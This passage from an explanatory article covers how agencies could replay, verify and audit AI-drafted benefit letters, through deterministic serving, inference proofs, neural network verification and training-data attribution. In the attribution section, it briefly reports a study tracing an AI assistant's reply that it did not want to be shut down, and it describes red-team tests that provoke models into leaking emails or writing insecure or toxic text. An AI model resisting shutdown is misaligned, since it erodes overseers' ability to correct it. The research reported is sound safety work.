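| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
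| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

One cause of these mismatches is Gemma's design, in which some layers process only a limited stretch of recent text. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether to apply this restriction, and the decision also changes the order of the arithmetic. Qin and colleagues say that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since they may fall outside what a mode was built to guarantee. Still, an agency cannot assume that a setting called "deterministic" makes output repeatable for every model.

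Vosti can vary how it groups and stores its work, but it must run the same sequence of floating-point operations for each token position. It therefore chooses its kernels at startup and never switches to faster ones. The proof that it follows this rule has two layers.

One layer covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages stored results. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, checks that the logits at each step depend only on the configuration and the request's own tokens. The central condition is that every stored result equals what the system would get by recomputing that text from scratch. The proof shows that each step preserves this condition, so it holds throughout a run. Two requests with the same prompt therefore get the same first logits. If they also have the same sampler state, they get the same first token, so their histories are still equal at the next step.

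The engine proof assumes that each GPU operation gives the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. The other layer establishes this for the kernels. An analyser compares two runs of a kernel, for example one with the request in a batch and one with it alone, and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to show that both perform the same operations in the same order on the request's data. It does not need to calculate rounding errors, because the same steps on the same inputs produce the same rounding.

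The proof assumes that some parts of the system work correctly, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the GPU itself and the translation between the two layers. It also assumes that certain values stay finite, which Vosti does not check while running. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed about 65,000 lines of proof, which a computer can check in under a minute.

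Qin and colleagues also tested the finished system on seven Llama and Gemma models. They made 784 comparisons for each model, and all 5,488 matched. Vosti wrote text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In a simulation of long working sessions, it was 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as those modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes. It runs on only one GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Most of the largest models now use that design.

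The paper distinguishes determinism from functional correctness. An engine that returned zero for every logit and always chose the same token would satisfy the paper's definition of determinism. Vosti's proof doesn't show that the engine correctly computes the model it is meant to run, and even a correctly computed model could misapply the income limit.

### What an auditor needs to replay a letter

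Suppose the man in San Diego appeals, and two years later an auditor wants to regenerate his letter. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, lists what it takes to reproduce the logits exactly with ordinary software:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server used
- the way the operator divided the model among several GPUs
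- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

This list covers only the arithmetic. The auditor also needs the sampler state, which includes the temperature, the seed and any cut-off such as top-k. The complete prompt is needed too, including any hidden instructions and retrieved documents. The county has to save the text of those documents because the content at a link may change. The county's income-limits page now lists $2,610, so a replay that fetched it again would start from a different prompt.

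Most of this is easy to record, since the batch size is only one number per step. Cankaya also found that separate GPUs of the same model gave identical results. Software versions matter more. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The auditor may not need the original type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and in one test on part of a small model it matched all 71 million intermediate values.

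The county only needs a copy of the letter to show what it sent. A replay can also show whether the recorded prompt and model produce that letter, and what the system would have written if the facts had been different. The Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that showing how different facts would have changed the result could be enough to explain an automated decision. An agency cannot make that comparison once it has lost access to the model.

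The output of a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, can be hard to repeat because the vendor holds the weights and controls the hardware, software and batch sizes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that the vendor can also change the model or withdraw the service, and that users cannot audit what it does. If a county had used OpenAI's hosted model GPT-3 to draft a letter in the summer of 2020, it could not regenerate the letter today, because OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. An agency could require the vendor by contract to preserve old versions and their settings, or it could run a model with downloadable weights itself and keep a copy of the weights and the software.

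### Evidence of which model ran

If the vendor supplies the record, the agency may also want evidence that the record is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a vendor could save money without the customer noticing. The vendor could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, compress the weights more than advertised, drop part of a long prompt or reuse an answer to a similar question.

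Running the computation again is the most direct check, but the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. An agency with its own copy of the model can regenerate a disputed letter. To audit many outputs, it can rerun a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens every day for a large model would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to reproduce a GPU's rounding.

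Some methods reduce the work of checking an output. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes that checkers rerun short random segments of the output, which in simulations was more than 12 times faster than regenerating all of it. Every checker must have identical hardware and software. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) avoids that requirement by storing a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and accepting small numerical differences between machines, though the checker still needs the model.

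A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check the computation. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the vendor to one set of weights. With each output, the vendor then supplies a proof that those weights produced the output from the given prompt. If the proof reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Such proofs require far more computing than the output itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 92.5 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. Proving a request of that length cost 6.4 cents, or about $6,400 for 100,000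 letters. Each proof is about 135 mebibytes, so the proofs for those letters would need about 14 terabytes of storage.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would reveal a model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public. The server must also run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results can change with the batch. On a standard test text, this version's most probable token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common benchmarks. An agency that wanted such proofs would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its letters and test that version's accuracy.

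Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. According to *Maverick* (2026), it takes 58.8 seconds on a high-end GPU to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling and would still pass a reply that the vendor had cut short.

Other systems save work by proving only random parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, checking such a proof takes about 12 milliseconds. Song's FlashProve-Next also lets the vendor keep its usual floating-point software. Under its default settings, however, a vendor could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. This kind of proof can expose a vendor that routinely uses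 a cheaper model, but it is weak evidence about a single word such as "ineligible".

Hardware attestation avoids these heavy computations. A chip with the necessary security features signs a statement identifying the software that ran on it. The agency must then trust the chip's manufacturer, secret keys and tamper protection. Song adds that this method works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Attestation may be good enough for an agency that already relies on its suppliers in other ways, but a claimant who trusts neither the agency nor the vendor has more reason to want a cryptographic proof.

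These methods give evidence only of which program turned a prompt into a text. If a clerk left the unemployment benefit out of the prompt, the proof for the resulting approval would still be valid.

### The same case in different words

Repeatability applies to one exact prompt. If someone rewords the prompt, even a deterministic system may give a different answer, and it will then repeat that answer every time it receives the new wording.

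*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, examines experiments in which scholars, lawyers and judges used language models to interpret legal texts. A federal appeals judge, for example, asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Grimmelmann and colleagues find that small changes to the model, its settings or the input could change the answers dramatically, often by enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare the method to surveying one person with improvised questions.

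In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed details of a prompt's layout, such as spacing and punctuation, without changing its content. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. That was the largest gap they found, in a small model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would vary.

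A county can use the same instructions for every letter, but it cannot as easily standardise how caseworkers write down the facts. One caseworker might write "unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks" and another "UI, $1,950.30 a month". If the model responds differently to the two, households with identical incomes could get different decisions, even if the system always gives the same output for the same prompt.

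The county can measure how often wording changes the outcome by taking cases with known answers and describing each in perhaps 20 ways. A deterministic server makes this test more informative, because any change must come from the wording and not from the load on the server. Deterministic output can also hide how uncertain an answer was. If the model gives "eligible" a probability of 51% and "ineligible" 49%, it will write "eligible" on every run under greedy decoding, and only a record of the probabilities will show how close the choice was.

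## What can be proved about a language model itself

Even if a server always gives the same output for the same prompt, the letter it produces can be wrong. Ruling out wrong letters in advance would require a proof about how the model behaves on prompts that nobody has tried. Researchers can now prove such things for small networks, very short replies and tasks with a short list of possible situations. Their methods do not yet work for a full-size model writing a full letter.

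### The statement to prove

Let X be the set of prompts that the system may receive, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the reply y after the prompt x. Let S(x, y) be a specification, a rule precise enough for a machine to check, which is true when y is an acceptable reply to x. The strict guarantee is then

for every x in X and every y with P(y | x) > 0, S(x, y) is true.

For the San Diego benefit letter, X could contain every prompt that describes a household of one with a gross income above $2,082, and S could require the letter to refuse assistance. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker, because it tolerates a stated share δ of bad replies:

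for every x in X, the probability that S(x, y) is true is at least 1 − δ.

If δ is one in a million, a county that sends 100,000 letters a year should expect at most one bad letter every ten years. The guarantee covers each prompt separately, so it protects a household with unusual circumstances as well as a typical one.

### What sampling rules out

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and softmax never makes any of those zero. Under plain sampling, every text up to the length limit can therefore follow every prompt, including a letter that grants assistance to a household far over the limit. Training can make that letter extremely unlikely. If the logit for "eligible" is 20 below the logit for "ineligible", the chance of "eligible" is about 1 in 485 million, but only an infinite gap would bring it to zero. (A real computer does round the very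 smallest probabilities down to zero, which removes some texts by accident, whether they are lawful or not.)

The critics are therefore right that a model with plain sampling cannot meet the strict guarantee, however well its developers train it, but it could still meet the probabilistic one.

Greedy decoding removes this obstacle because it allows only one possible reply to each prompt. The model is then an ordinary function from prompts to texts, and the strict guarantee could hold. Proving it would still require showing that the reply is lawful for every prompt in X.

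Truncated sampling falls in between. Top-k sampling with a limit of 50 tokens makes many texts impossible, but "eligible" and "ineligible" will usually both be among the 50 at the point where a letter states the decision. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%. If "ineligible" has a probability of 96%, the program cannot write "eligible", but at 94% both words remain possible. The guarantee then depends on the exact probabilities after each prompt, which the county wanted to avoid relying on.

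An operator can also block a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. This works for every prompt, whatever the model has learned. But blocking "eligible" does not prevent the model from writing "you qualify", or from spelling out the blocked word in smaller pieces. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar, prevents such outputs only to the extent that the grammar captures the intended rule.

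### What a clean test record proves

Testing supports a claim about the average case. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure give a bound of about 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

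A few hundred trials are easy to run and would be informative for many purposes. A county does not need three million trials to compare a model with its present practice. The payment error rate in American food assistance is about 11%, although that figure measures errors in money, not in letters.

The very low bounds are hard to reach because the trials must be independent and must come from the real caseload. A county with 100,000 cases a year would need 30 years to supply three million cases. Generating 1,000 letters for each of 3,000 cases would also produce three million letters, but only 3,000 of the cases would be independent. This test would show how often chance causes an error in a letter for those cases, but little about other cases. Invented cases are easier to produce, but the bound then applies to the invented mix of cases. The evidence also becomes outdated, since a new income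 limit every October changes the prompts.

A model can have a low average failure rate and still get every case in a small group wrong. Suppose one case in 10,000 involves an unusual combination of incomes, and the model fails on every such case. A random test of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of including none of them. The overall failure rate is low, as the test indicates, but the probabilistic guarantee does not hold for any household with that combination of incomes.

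### More prompts than anyone can try

There are too many possible prompts to check a language model by running every one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of just ten tokens. A system that tried a billion per second would need more than 10³³ years to run them all.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only observe a model's answers, and must never give a false assurance, has to try every prompt in the worst case, however it chooses its test prompts, because the only prompt that produces a failure could be the last one left. Verification becomes practical only if the set of prompts has a structure that a program can use, such as a fixed grammar.

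The benefit calculation can have such a structure. Suppose the county uses a fixed template with two blanks for the two incomes, each a whole number of dollars below 5,000, which allows 25 million prompts. At 1,000 a second, the county could run all of them in about seven hours, and with greedy decoding on a deterministic server the result would be a proof for that template. If the incomes include cents, as the San Diego figures do, there are 250 billion prompts and the run would take about eight years. If caseworkers write free text, the method is impractical. With a template this rigid, the county hardly needs a language model for this step, because one line of ordinary code can add the two numbers and compare the total with $2,082.

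### Calculating with ranges

Verifiers for neural networks analyze the network's internals, calculating with whole ranges of numbers instead of trying inputs one at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the standard approach, in which the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the permitted set that breaks the property. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

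The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. The limits always contain the true values, so the verifier never certifies a false property, but they can be much too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each of which lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so it also lies between −2 and 2, but the interval method treats the two results as independent and gives −4 to 4. A better technique, CROWN, expresses each limit as a linear formula in the original inputs, which preserves the relationship between the results and gives the exact range here.

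When the limits are still too wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method can only show that the sum is at most 2. Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves a limit of 1, because the second term is zero when x is at least zero and the first term is zero when x is negative. This splitting is the "branch" in branch-and-bound, the method most leading verifiers use.

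The number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, so 300 of them could in theory produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about a network. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Language models usually contain smoother operations than ReLU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that these make verification at least as hard.

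NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have improved a great deal on ordinary cases. A classic test uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition allowed 116 seconds for each check in 2026.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

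Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 programs that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For this network, the programs had to determine whether small changes to an image's pixels could alter its classification. Some problems involved changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528.

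The competition's two transformers, the type of network behind language models, were far smaller. They classified images and had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers had also replaced one standard component with another because transformers are hard to verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is about a million times as large.

One set of problems does involve language, and it includes a classifier that recognises when a person is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose that it is one. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right class for every list in a region around several paraphrases. An agency could use such a classifier to filter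 requests, but the proof would cover only the small network and not the language model that produces the numbers.

Even a successful proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while the network rounds its results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to a boundary can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Progress may come quickly, since the second-place program, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers and two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

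Work on actual language models analyzes one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how replacing words in a sentence with synonyms affects a layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For each word, they defined a region containing the numerical representations of its synonyms, then bounded how far a simpler stand-in network could depart from the layer's own computation anywhere in that region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies individual components in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, across sets of five paraphrases.

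Ladner and Althoff propose covering the whole model by linking proofs about its layers. For each layer, the verifier assumes a range of inputs and proves a range of outputs. If every layer's output range fits inside the range assumed for the next, the separate proofs combine into one about the model. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the assumed range was still about five times too small. They also found that swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's most probable next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove that a synonym never changes that model's most probable next token.

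Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes on one GPU to check a network with a single very wide layer. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each, but made the calculated limits much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the limits unchanged and reduced peak memory by between 34% and 39%.

Most of these proofs also show that similar inputs get the same answer, a property that fits a benefit rule badly. Incomes of $2,082 and $2,083 are nearly identical inputs, but the law requires different answers for them. Two caseworkers' descriptions of the same household should get the same answer, even though they may share hardly any words. A useful proof would need to cover a set of prompts defined by legally relevant facts, but nobody has a simple way to describe, for example, all the texts that report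 an income of $2,678.41.

### Calculating the probability of a bad reply

Standard verifiers treat one pass through a network as a fixed function, but writing a letter takes a language model hundreds of passes, with a random choice of token after each. Several researchers therefore calculate what the model may write after one prompt, or a short list of prompts, instead of trying to cover every prompt.

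*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) represents text generation as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. The starting text is the first state. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, gets the next-token probabilities from the model and keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 80%, or their number reaches a limit, such as 15. Each token it keeps leads to a new state, and all the remaining probability goes to a single dead-end state. The tool repeats this for a few tokens and scores each text, for example for gendered words. A program called Storm then calculates the answer to a query in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the chance of ever reaching a state of this kind is below 1%".

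The team applied this method to BERT, an older language model, and to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, looking between two and ten tokens ahead. For Mistral-7B and the opening "The player won because", looking five tokens ahead produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The calculated chance that a text would lean towards men was 3.65%, compared with 0.3% for women.

These figures are exact for the texts that the tool kept, but they are only lower limits for the model. If the tool keeps exactly 80% of the probability at each step, only 33% remains after five steps, and the other 67% belongs to continuations that nobody examined. Several models received a result of zero, but this does not prove that they will never produce the text.

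In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) also checked models that make a series of decisions. They start from a complete formal description of a task's states, the available actions and their possible consequences. A program describes the current state in a prompt, the model outputs an action, and the program adds only the states that this action could lead to. When no new states appear, Storm calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state. The method requires the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the team fixed the random seeds. It also requires decisions to depend only on the current state.

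The tasks were small games, and the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one game, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. Four of the five models had a 96% to 98% probability of eventually falling into the water, compared with 18% for a conventional program trained by trial and error. Mistral-7B was proved safe, with a probability of zero, but it could never reach the goal, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route passes through seven. Running the models took most of the time. A small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, needed over four hours for 17 states and exceeded a five-hour limit in a simple stock-trading game.

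A benefits office could use this method when a case moves through a fairly small number of recorded stages and the prompt contains only fields from a form. The method would not cover a caseworker's free-text notes, because nobody can list their possible states.

*BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues at the University of Illinois, improves on LLMChecker by keeping account of all the probability it has not examined. Suppose a prompt asks for a short verdict. After one pass, the model gives "ineligible" 90%, "eligible" 6% and "not" 4%, and for simplicity the reply ends after either of the first two. A correct verdict then has a probability of at least 90%, and of at most 94% if everything that begins with "not" turns out to be correct. Another pass might show that "not eligible" accounts for three of the four remaining points, which narrows the range to between 93% and 94%. In general,

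lower bound = total probability of finished replies that satisfy the rule

upper bound = 1 − total probability of finished replies that break it.

BEAVER stores the beginnings of replies in a tree and always extends the most probable unfinished one. It stops when every unfinished beginning has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when it runs out of budget. The bounds are valid whenever it stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer passes through the model.

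The BEAVER study tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each test used 300 prompts with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not describe ordinary use. BEAVER classed a prompt as safe if it could prove that the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and as risky if it could prove that the chance was lower.

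| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that repeatedly samples replies, using less than a quarter as many passes. Sampling wastes effort because it often draws the same reply again.

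Even with replies of at most 32 tokens, BEAVER could not classify between 40% and 54% of the prompts about code. Each unfinished beginning may be very unlikely, but their combined probability can be large. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds were 68% and 91%. A benefit letter is much longer, at several hundred tokens. A 90% threshold would also allow 10,000 bad letters in 100,000. The method looks much more practical for a single field containing the verdict, where one or two passes may reveal nearly all the probability.

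BEAVER also requires the model's probabilities for every next token, which many hosted services do not provide. Its results hold only for sampling at temperature 1, and they depend on the program that checks the replies. If that program misses a kind of insecure code, the guarantee does not cover it.

Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and use ordinary statistics to generalize from the results. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of their hostile prompts about code are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. A county could do the same with prompts from its own files, but the 3/n rule would limit what it could conclude. If BEAVER certified all 300 prompts in a random sample, the county could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its prompts lack the certified property.

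### Whether Rice's theorem makes verification impossible

Some people argue that efforts to prove things about a language model must fail in principle, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether what it computes has a given property, such as "never approves a household over the limit". The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

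The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and inputs of unlimited length. A language model with fixed weights, a maximum prompt length and a maximum reply length has a finite number of prompts and replies. In principle, a computer could check each one against the rule, so the question is decidable. For a single prompt, BEAVER would eventually compute the exact probability if its tolerance were set to zero and the length of replies were capped. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and no computer could check them all in practice. Better methods can reduce the amount of computation needed for particular models and rules, as they did for the aircraft networks.

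Rice's theorem also allows proofs about individual programs, since it only rules out a single method that works for all of them. For example, Qin and colleagues proved that their serving software, Vosti, is deterministic, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is deterministic.

The specification can still make verification undecidable. If a model writes computer code and the code must be secure, no program can judge every possible reply correctly. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore use a fixed list of checks for insecure patterns, and their guarantee covers only those checks. The income test in a benefit letter is decidable because a program can always compare two numbers.

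The theorem matters more for AI agents, systems in which a model repeatedly uses tools and stores information for later. Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with unlimited external memory can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can determine how every such agent will behave. An actual agent has limited storage, and its operator can limit the number of steps. That leaves a finite number of cases to check, though vastly more than for a single reply. The operator can reduce that number by restricting what the agent may do. If an agent can issue a payment only through a program that first checks the income limit, a proof about that program covers every payment, whatever text the model produces.

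## Tracing an output to the training data

When a language model states an income limit that was not in its prompt, nobody can look up where it learned the figure. Training on billions of documents adjusts a single set of numbers, the model's weights. Researchers can estimate which documents affected an output, and their best estimates are now accurate for small amounts of training data. For the far larger collections used in the first stage of training, the estimates are too expensive to check properly.

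### Why the weights keep no record

During training, a program gives the model a batch of documents and measures the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the batch

The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

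The final weights do not show which steps produced them. If a weight went from 0 to 0.7, two documents could have added 0.3 and 0.4, or one could have added 0.9 and the other subtracted 0.2. The contributions also depend on each other, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches produced. Removing one early document would therefore alter every later step.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 144 tokens for each of the model's 32 billion weights. Even one sentence of a benefit letter draws on many documents. A model may have learned the phrase "gross income" from tax guides, the tone from official letters and the grammar from nearly all of its training data.

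### What retraining would show

The ideal measure of a document's contribution is how the output would change if the developer trained the model again without it. Let f be a number that describes the output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model writes "ineligible" after a given prompt. Then

contribution of z = average f with z in the training data − average f without z

The averages are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. A positive result means that document z made the word more likely.

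Measuring this for every document in OLMo's training data would require 3.2 billion retrainings. Even at an hour each, which is far too optimistic for a model of that size, running them one after another would take about 365,000 years.

Even retraining the model once per document would not be enough, because the same data can produce different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variation caused by chance with that caused by changing the data. For two small language models, chance produced 19% and 39% as much variance as changing the data did. For an image classifier, it produced 3.4 times as much. If a model retrained once without a document became more likely to write "eligible", an auditor could not tell whether the document's removal was responsible.

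Removing documents one at a time can also miss their combined effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of documents, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Suppose groups 1 and 2 both explain which income counts, and groups 3 and 4 both give the limit. Removing any single group changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing. Removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail, but removing groups 1 and 3 does not. Four separate scores cannot distinguish these pairs, because the groups are interchangeable and would all get the same score.

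Researchers therefore use retraining mainly to test less compute-intensive methods on small models. They remove random portions of the data, retrain, and compare the results with the method's predictions. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the method ranks all the results correctly and about 0 if its ranking is random.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

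Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of a document from the trained model alone:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on document z. The term ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction of weight change that makes the document less probable, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces movement in directions that would quickly make the model worse on the other documents. The term ∇f(θ) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents, N, estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z. Removing z has the opposite effect.

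A model with one weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose training fits θ to 100 household incomes, with half the squared error as the loss. The best value is the average, say $2,000. If someone adds a household with an income of $3,010, ∇L for that household is 2,000 − 3,010 = −1,010. Since ∇f and H are both 1, the influence is 1,010. Dividing by the 100 original households gives an estimated rise in θ of $10.10. Recalculating the average with 101 households gives a rise of exactly $10.

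The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, as it has here. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, 2023) acknowledges that influence functions poorly match the results of actually retraining such networks. The functions estimate only how the weights would shift if training gave the document slightly more emphasis while keeping the model close to its present state.

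The other difficulty is the size of the full Hessian, which would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not just repeating a few memorised texts. One test traced an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, they included a scene with a lonely spaceship computer and another with a man dying of thirst in a desert. If this pattern holds for official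 letters, the documents that influenced a sentence may not look like sources for it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also report that the documents that influence a factual answer often do not state the fact.

These results came from a search of only part of the training data. Grosse and colleagues also left out fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples that turns a raw model into an assistant.

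### How well newer methods predict retraining

Attribution has improved most for fine-tuning. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix all the random choices in a training run and work backwards through its saved steps to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final model. When they removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. The established methods EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

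MAGIC traces the outputs of the particular model that an agency used, whereas earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. But tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share this computation between outputs. On a model with 92 million parameters and 2,048 fine-tuning examples, the full method scored 0.995, while the best version that shared 50 backward runs among 500 outputs scored 0.39.

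A county that had fine-tuned a model on 2,000 of its old letters could use such a method, or it could test directly whether certain letters caused an error. If 50 of the letters wrongly left out unemployment benefit, engineers could remove them, fine-tune the model again several times and see whether the error became rarer. They could not do the same for the trillions of tokens used to train the model before the county received it.

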